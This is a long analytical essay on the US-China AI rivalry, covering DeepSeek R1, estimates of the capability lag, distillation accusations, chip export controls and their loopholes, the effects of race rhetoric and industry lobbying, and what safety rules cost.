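Amodei's argument about cost is convincing, but he claims too much about the controls. He says that DeepSeek had a respectable stock of chips, many of them bought legally, and was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. If so, R1 was hardly a test of the controls, and its success can't show either that they failed or, as Amodei claims, that they were working. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was no obstacle but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This remark,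 which hawks often quote, suggests that DeepSeek worried about how the controls would affect its future, even though it still had enough chips for V3.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the ARC-AGI team considered much more important than R1. The objection matters for secrecy because, if a laboratory can teach a good base model to reason by checking its answers automatically, hiding a leading model's reasoning won't keep the method secret for long.

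Three months after R1's release, Brundage and Werner took a position between the two camps. They thought the controls had slowed China but expected it to get very powerful AI even if it stayed behind.

R1 supports the claim that nobody can hold a secure lead, but it doesn't follow that racing is futile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the best hardware controls couldn't completely stop progress in the countries they target. But someone who thinks a few months could be decisive would still want those months. R1 is a much bigger problem for hawks who want a lead of a year or two so that the United States can use some of that time for safety.

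### How far behind Chinese models are

Since R1, several organisations have tried to measure the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Epoch AI has used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and has listed a separate result for hacking on its page *Open-weight models*.

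| Source | What it compared with the best American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on hacking | 6–7 months |

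Some of the differences come from which models were compared. Epoch's May estimate covers the best open-weight model from any country, so it leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private, though Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models. CAISI looked at one model, V4-Pro. In June another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which did better than V4-Pro in AISI's hacking tests.

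The method of counting matters almost as much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, but five months behind counting from the day Gemini 3 Pro overtook that level. Epoch uses the second method, and it also treats an open model as having caught up if the older model isn't clearly better given statistical uncertainty. Epoch says its estimate would rise from four months to six if it required the open model to have the higher score.

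AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulations are closer to real attacks than the short tasks are, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

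The same model can look level with leading American models or far behind them, depending on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at building website interfaces. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models.

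Most of the known errors make the gap look too small. Developers can tune models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep some of their best models private, so outsiders can't score them. Other errors make the gap look too large. Some outside companies that host Chinese models may run them badly, according to the same analysis, and AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated the open models.

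These measures don't show how much AI a country can run, how well its businesses and armed forces use it, or whether a Chinese laboratory could take the lead. They also describe only past performance, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The practical effects of the lag can also change while its length stays the same. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. A Chinese model seven months behind had little practical use in 2025, but by late 2026 one equally far behind could replace an American product or help a hacker.

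### The dispute over distillation

One explanation for the small gap is that Chinese companies copy stronger models by distilling them. This means training a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which doesn't require the stronger model's code or weights. DeepSeek showed how well this works by using R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the competition mathematics problems, not far below R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent.

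In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has since reported further campaigns by seven laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

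The US government had made similar accusations earlier in 2026, and it gave more detail on 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' claims. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies were said to have hidden their location behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over many accounts. DeepSeek had reportedly used the material to help train V3 and R1, so its $5.6 million figure omitted the true cost of its data.

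The advisory called distillation "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. Much of its reply defended distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also said that American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. The two governments therefore disagree about both what happened and whether it was wrong. Using fake accounts to get around a supplier's rules is harder to defend than distillation itself.

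### How much copying explains

The advisory's figures describe how much material the companies took, not how much it helped them. There is some reason to doubt that copying was central to R1, since R1-Zero learned to reason from automatically checked answers and OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that would have been most useful to copy. Outputs from American models could still have improved V3 or supplied examples for the later stages of R1's training.

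Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how AI companies with less computing power can keep up with richer rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Such companies could invent better methods, reimplement other companies' methods or distil their models. Epoch doubts that the first two give poorer companies much of an advantage, since richer laboratories also invent methods and can read what others publish. Distillation helps poorer companies more. Four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several, but less than ten.

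By a rough calculation, if methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and nothing else changes, a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would be about 20 months behind. If the leaders also quadruple their computing power every year, they advance faster, so the same shortfall would put the company only about ten months behind. Epoch's average lag for Chinese models is seven months, so something is making up between three and 13 months. Distillation that cut the computing power needed by a factor of three would reduce the lag by about five to ten months.

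Distillation could therefore explain most or all of the catching up, but so could efficient engineering like that behind V3, and nobody has separated their effects. Kimi K3's uneven results may be a clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at hacking. That is plausible, since a model trained on another model's outputs learns most about the skills that model readily demonstrates, but Moonshot may have cared more about other skills.

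Bessent concluded that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Epoch agrees that distillation is mainly a way to catch up. But it points out that a company that has caught up is better placed to overtake later with its own invention.

### Which predictions did best

Brundage and Werner's prediction that Chinese AI would become very capable but remain behind has held up best, though they had the advantage of writing after R1. Aschenbrenner, writing earlier, correctly predicted that American laboratories would struggle to keep their advances to themselves, but spying was only part of the problem. Chinese companies could also read published research, work out how a product had been made, or buy its answers. Securing data centres would not stop them from buying answers while American laboratories kept selling access to their models.

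Amodei's predictions have a mixed record. The United States has stayed ahead, as he expected. He also said R1 came at a brief moment when several companies could make good reasoning models cheaply, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". But Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all stayed within months of the frontier since then. He expected the gap in chips to grow a lot with the next generation of data centres. In April 2026 Epoch guessed that the overall gap in computing power had not changed much, though it thought it might soon widen. Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might already be widening. Amodei's forecast for a world of million-chip projects runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

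Katzke and Futerman never tested their claim about secrecy against a commercial product, so R1 provides little evidence about whether a government could hide a project. But it weakens their hope that monitoring would be easy. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips is small by 2026 standards. Although V3 was nowhere near superintelligence, it showed how much efficiency can shrink the site that inspectors would have to find.

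Both camps can accept that China is a fast follower. Hawks conclude that the United States should prevent the copying, while cooperation advocates conclude that American laboratories should slow down, since China would then slow down too.

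## Whether chip export controls make the world safer

A laboratory that copies its rivals still needs chips to train and run the copy. Hawks want to keep those chips from China because they expect this to lengthen the American lead. Critics think export controls delay China only a little and make Beijing more self-reliant and more hostile. Which side is right depends on how much the controls slow Chinese AI and how much trouble they provoke.

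### What the controls cover

One set of rules limits finished chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Since October 2023, the main limit for sales to China has been a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000.

Another set of controls covers the machines that make chips. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, Paul Triolo explains that the October 2022 rules treated 16- or 14-nanometre logic chips as the start of "advanced" production. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, and he objects that the leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips. China can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so its factories rely on older deep ultraviolet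 ones. Anthropic wants tighter limits on the older machines and their servicing.

Washington has changed the rules often, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that just complied with them.

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the best AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to catch chips Nvidia had modified for China |
| December 2024 | Restricted more tools and many more Chinese companies |
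| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce |
| April 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, but allowed sales again that summer |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case reviews for chips up to the H200's level |
| November 2026 | Restricted data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

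The H200 decision could matter more than any of the leaks. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year. According to Triolo, officials had not approved any by late February. But in November a House committee said that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Approved chips don't always reach the buyer, so the number delivered may be lower.

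### Where they leak

Smugglers supply some of the chips that China can't legally buy. Anthropic points to a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. City Journal cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whose median estimate is that smuggling provided 10 percent of China's AI training capacity in 2024, though the share might have been as high as 40 percent. The hardware in a single smuggling case is often worth more than the annual enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls.

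Renting chips abroad was a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly bar a data centre in Malaysia from selling a Chinese company time on its chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The Institute for Progress expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026).

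The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets these rentals. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China "a significant volume" of computing power. That means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) at one site or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. American companies that meet reporting requirements don't need the separate licences for chips bound for Singapore, Brazil and three other countries.

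The administration was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent had pushed for action for months and got it hours before he left for Asia with Trump.

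The rule still leaves gaps. Officials will review applications case by case, and Chinese companies can still rent chips from data centres inside the United States. A company that rented 750 chips, just under the limit, could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 in about five months if the chips worked as fast as DeepSeek's own, though newer models need far more computing power. The rule may also face a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

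### How large the American advantage is

To support its case, Anthropic says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. It also says that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls.

The Huawei projection comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire explains that the measure is chip quality multiplied by quantity. The output figures are generous to Huawei, but the projection also depends on Nvidia's total. If Huawei makes twice as many chips and its share still halves, Nvidia's total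 must roughly quadruple in a year, unless the average quality of Huawei's chips changes a lot.

The projection also compares only two companies' output, so it doesn't measure the chips each country can use. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent. It also leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, and including those would increase the American advantage.

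The 11-fold figure is harder to assess because Anthropic credits it to "one study" without giving the assumptions behind it or the year it applies to. More importantly, Anthropic doesn't say how large the advantage would be without tighter controls, so the figure can't show how much difference those controls would make. Some estimates of the existing advantage are just as high.

| Source | What it compares | US advantage |
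|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Each country's share of advanced AI chips, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| RAND, May 2025 | Total computing capacity | About 10 to 1 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Access to computing power under tighter controls | About 11 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power | About 16 to 1 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the lowest figure. It expected the two countries' shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats computing power as a supply of AI workers: a country with ten times as much can put ten times as many to work. On that view, China could match the best American model and still have far less AI at work.

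### How many months the controls buy

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. A company with a fixed budget could then buy about 38 percent less. If training methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei has guessed, the company would make up the difference in about four months. If its computing power also quadrupled every year, it would take about two months.

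If the United States ended all renting abroad and all smuggling, it might add a similar delay. China would lose about 40 percent of the computing power it is forecast to have at the end of 2027, or another two to four months of progress. These figures are rough, and a severe shortage could slow China more than high prices would. But they suggest that the controls explain part of China's lag, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average, and that a lead of one or two years would require much more than closing loopholes.

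### How controls might make AI safer

Hawks mainly want more time, and they think extra computing power would widen the American lead. Anthropic argues that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese labs cite the chip shortage as one of the main things holding them back.

Controls might also leave fewer companies at the frontier, which would make those that remain easier to supervise. This idea goes back to compute governance, which was at first meant to prevent misuse by anyone, not only China, according to Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review. Using controls this way hasn't worked well so far, since several Chinese companies remain close behind the best American ones.

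A third benefit would be bargaining power, because Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. It has already made a bargain over chips, though not about safety. The Business Times described a tacit understanding in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. Hawks who want to keep the controls whatever China does can't claim this benefit, because they wouldn't be willing to trade the controls away.

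The supply chain might also help inspectors check an agreement, but this depends on knowing where the chips are. The November rule helps a little by making data centres investigate who owns their customers. But Triolo says the controls have forced American companies to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories, so those companies know much less about what the factories can do. This lost knowledge will matter more as China builds its own supply chain.

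### How controls might backfire

Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, makes the fullest case against the controls. He wrote both the Cairo Review essay and the Asia Society essay, so their agreement isn't independent support.

He argues that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). When Washington announced the November rule, shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, rose as much as 9 percent.

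Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that restrictions on equipment have left SMIC stuck at 7 nanometres. Both arguments have some merit. Chip controls give Huawei customers, but equipment controls limit what it can sell them, so Huawei would benefit most from a policy that was strict about chips and lax about equipment.

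Retaliation is easier to document. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes as a response to the Biden administration's chip controls. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Triolo also blames the chip controls for the licences that China began requiring for seven rare earth elements in April 2025. The licensing rules could do more damage than the ban, since he says every American missile guidance system contains rare earth magnets. But VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links the April measures to Trump's new tariffs. The chip controls may have led Beijing to prepare the licensing rules that it then used in response to the tariffs.

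China responded cautiously to the November rule. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban until 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was being patient but might still act, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Triolo had predicted that China's hold over rare earths would constrain American policy towards it for a decade. The rule shows that either this hold is weaker than he thought or Washington is taking a bigger risk than it realises.

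The worry about Taiwan is more speculative. Triolo shares FP Analytics' fear that Beijing might move against the island if American companies neared AGI. Export controls could add to the danger because if China can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it loses less if a war destroys the factories. However, China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the controls, and Triolo offers no evidence that the controls have changed China's plans. Beijing might fear an American breakthrough just as much if it could buy the chips.

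Finally, Triolo goes too far when he says that American policy has blocked progress towards international rules on AI safety. Four days after Washington released the November rule, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Still, China's foreign ministry had said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed. If Beijing believes that, it has less reason to rely on American promises about something as hard to check as a slowdown.

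### Why the camps don't line up

Some cooperation advocates support the controls because they want time to negotiate. Brundage and Werner expect the controls to provide little else. Brundage also co-wrote one of the early papers that Triolo credits with drawing attention to computing power.

People who want to slow AI everywhere have less reason to support controls aimed only at China. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell American laboratories the ones China doesn't get, so those laboratories advance faster. The controls would change who has the chips more than how many are in use. They slow AI overall only if they reduce total chip production or American laboratories hold back too.

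On the other side, many who want America to win would sell chips to China, though few of them are motivated by fear of catastrophe. They hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, deny customers to Huawei and earn money for American research. Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of sales, returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November with Trump's help. In an interview reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Triolo calls this kind of approach a "sliding scale", in which the export limit rises as technology improves.

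A sliding scale would keep each chip sold to China behind the best American ones, but McGuire points out that many weaker chips can together provide a lot of computing power. The policy would also need to limit how many chips are sold. Selling chips may not hold Huawei back either. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

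Amodei attacked the H200 decision at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is exaggerated, since chips soon become outdated and China already has many. But he is right that Washington can't take the chips back if it later decides the sale was a mistake. His views have changed since 2017, when, as Triolo recalls, he warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

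### What evidence would settle the dispute

The November rule offers a test. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get licences. If officials refuse most of the licences and stop the smuggling, Chinese models should fall roughly two to four months further behind than they otherwise would. This would be hard to see in test scores, because estimates of the gap vary by more than this. The effect would show sooner in the size of Chinese training runs and the price of rented chips, though new H200 deliveries could hide it altogether.

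Researchers could test whether controls speed up China's chip industry by comparing Huawei's actual output with the two million and four million chips that the Council on Foreign Relations assumed. Output well above those figures, with better chips, would support Triolo's view. Researchers would also need to estimate what China would have built without the controls, perhaps by comparing its chip industry with industries that Beijing subsidised just as heavily but that the United States did not restrict.

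Beijing's reaction will be easier to observe. China's pause on its additional rare earth controls expires on 10 January 2027, and its suspension of the gallium ban expires on 27 January. If China let either lapse because of the chip rule while tariffs stayed the same, that would be good evidence that chip controls provoke retaliation on their own.

The risk of war is much harder to measure. Suppose someone thinks the extra lead reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent, and regards a war over Taiwan as equally bad. The controls are worth having only if they raise the chance of war by less than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate the chance of war that precisely, so people with the same evidence about chips could still disagree about whether the controls make the world safer.

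## How talk of a race shapes policy and serves industry

Many cooperation advocates think that American talk about China does harm, separate from any effect of the chip controls. They claim that describing AI as a race helps to start one, and that companies invoke China to get rules that suit them. He and Heeks found critics making both claims when they reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war". The two claims need separate evidence, because a company could use the race cynically without affecting Beijing, and a sincere warning could alarm Beijing as much as a cynical one.

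### How the prophecy would fulfil itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has been making the first claim for most of a decade. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Transformer. The process would work like this:

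1. American leaders announce that they are racing China for dominance in AI.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States means to use AI against them.
3. They spend more on advanced AI, and advisers who favour caution lose influence.
4. Americans take the spending as proof that China was racing all along, and speed up.

When American leaders announce an AI race, the announcement could be false at the time and true a few years later. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology, think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true.

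The "missile gap" is a partial precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it kept enlarging its missile force. A mistaken belief about a rival can evidently help drive a build-up. The episode is weaker evidence that the rival then builds up in response, because the Soviet build-up that followed had other causes, including the humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

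### Whether American words changed Chinese policy

The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank. She was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The anecdote fits the third step, but it is one person's remark and doesn't show that any policy changed. China announced its own plan for governing AI at the same conference. Two months later, its regulators published the second version of their safety framework, with more emphasis on the risk of losing control of AI than in the first. These documents show little sign that the Action Plan weakened the cautious side in Beijing.

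The timing also raises doubts, because American alarm about an AI race followed China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The newer AI Plus programme resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread the internet through Chinese industry. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that AI Plus is very much in line with how the Party imagined AI six years earlier. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke trace China's AI policy to domestic aims, above all the wish to depend less on cheap exports.

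Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke use this continuity to argue that China isn't racing to AGI. But if years of American race talk have left China's goals about where they were, the self-fulfilling prophecy has not yet come true. Ó hÉigeartaigh can answer that he is warning about what might happen, and that China might respond differently once it has more chips. One possible sign of change is the five-year plan of March 2026, in which Chinese leaders said that the country would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the wording is cautious, and the success of ChatGPT and DeepSeek would explain it at least as well as anything American politicians said.

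American actions have had a clearer effect. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that restrictions raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China. It also describes how Chinese companies adapted by using permitted chips, better software and models that need less computing power. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which China, cornered by American controls, looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan.

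Talk of a race may therefore affect Beijing indirectly, by persuading Washington to impose restrictions that Beijing then responds to. There is some evidence that it persuades Washington. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation about AI back to China and said their moves were meant to keep China from winning. If the effect is indirect, speaking more gently would achieve little unless American policy changed too.

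### The reply that the rivalry is real

Hawks answer that the two countries are rivals whether or not anyone calls it a race. Their critics accept much of this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambitions, and in The Wire China Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call rivalry inevitable for now. Ó hÉigeartaigh also finds it plausible, in a passage of *The Most Dangerous Fiction* quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI will at some point let the leader make its advantage permanent. He disagrees with hawks mainly about what China is doing today.

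Race talk could still make a real rivalry more dangerous. In the middle case of the earlier two-country example, each country should hold back only if it is at least 64 percent confident that the other will. If talk of a race lowered that confidence from 70 percent to 60, racing would become the better choice, even though neither country's aims had changed. A hawk would say that the lower figure may be right, in which case the talk is a useful warning. Whether the talk does harm therefore depends a good deal on its accuracy, and the public evidence that China is racing to AGI is thin.

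### What companies have asked for in China's name

American technology companies were citing competition with China to resist regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies and security officials using the same argument to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to call for more state support.

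OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the government for the AI Action Plan warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). According to Transformer, the submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman had already warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

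Meta has been vaguer. In an August 2026 statement quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Almost any relaxation of the rules could count as accelerating innovation.

Industry-funded groups have made more specific demands. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before their release. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said that "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. Leading the Future, a political committee launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million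 and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Another group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat, according to a WIRED report cited in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

Critics of the patchwork of American state AI laws overlook China's own. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that Chinese local governments are pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, although Beijing keeps more authority than Washington does. Both countries show signs of moving towards a fragmented system. State laws may still be a nuisance for American companies, but Chinese companies don't necessarily face a single set of rules either.

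Nvidia uses the race to argue against export controls, which most hawks support. It calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agrees, and defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. Anthropic wants to win by withholding chips. Both sides argue from the wish to beat China, so that wish is not a reason to prefer one policy over the other.

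### Tracing the influence

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote policies ranging from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote an account for Transformer that presents public statements alongside lobbying, government contracts and the careers of officials.

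Defence contractors were among those who benefited early from talk of a race. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive used similar language, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Under Biden, several officials behind the chip controls came from circles worried about AGI, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, funded two of the research institutes that shaped the administration's thinking. Under Trump, advisers with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel also described AI as a race, but used the idea to argue for deregulation and exports.

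This is good evidence that the people who invoked China had access and something to gain, but weaker evidence that they changed policy. Palantir might have won its contracts anyway, and Congress had its own reasons to worry about China. People who feared catastrophe also did much to bring about the chip controls, and their warnings about China gave others an argument against safety rules, so the history doesn't divide neatly into cynical companies and disinterested safety advocates.

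### Whether safety rules would cost America its lead

The industry's argument against regulation depends on how much the rules would slow American companies. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate this in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

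To estimate the cost of safety testing, Alexander started with the budgets of two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that similar work would cost a large company $25 million. He guessed that training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested 1 percent instead. He added another 1 percent for demands likely to come next, such as outside audits. By this estimate, if the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

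Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power takes equally long, his figures imply the following losses:

| Change | US advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules costing 2 percent | 9.8 to 1 | 3–6 days |
| Ten rules costing 10 percent each | 5 to 1 | 4–7 months |
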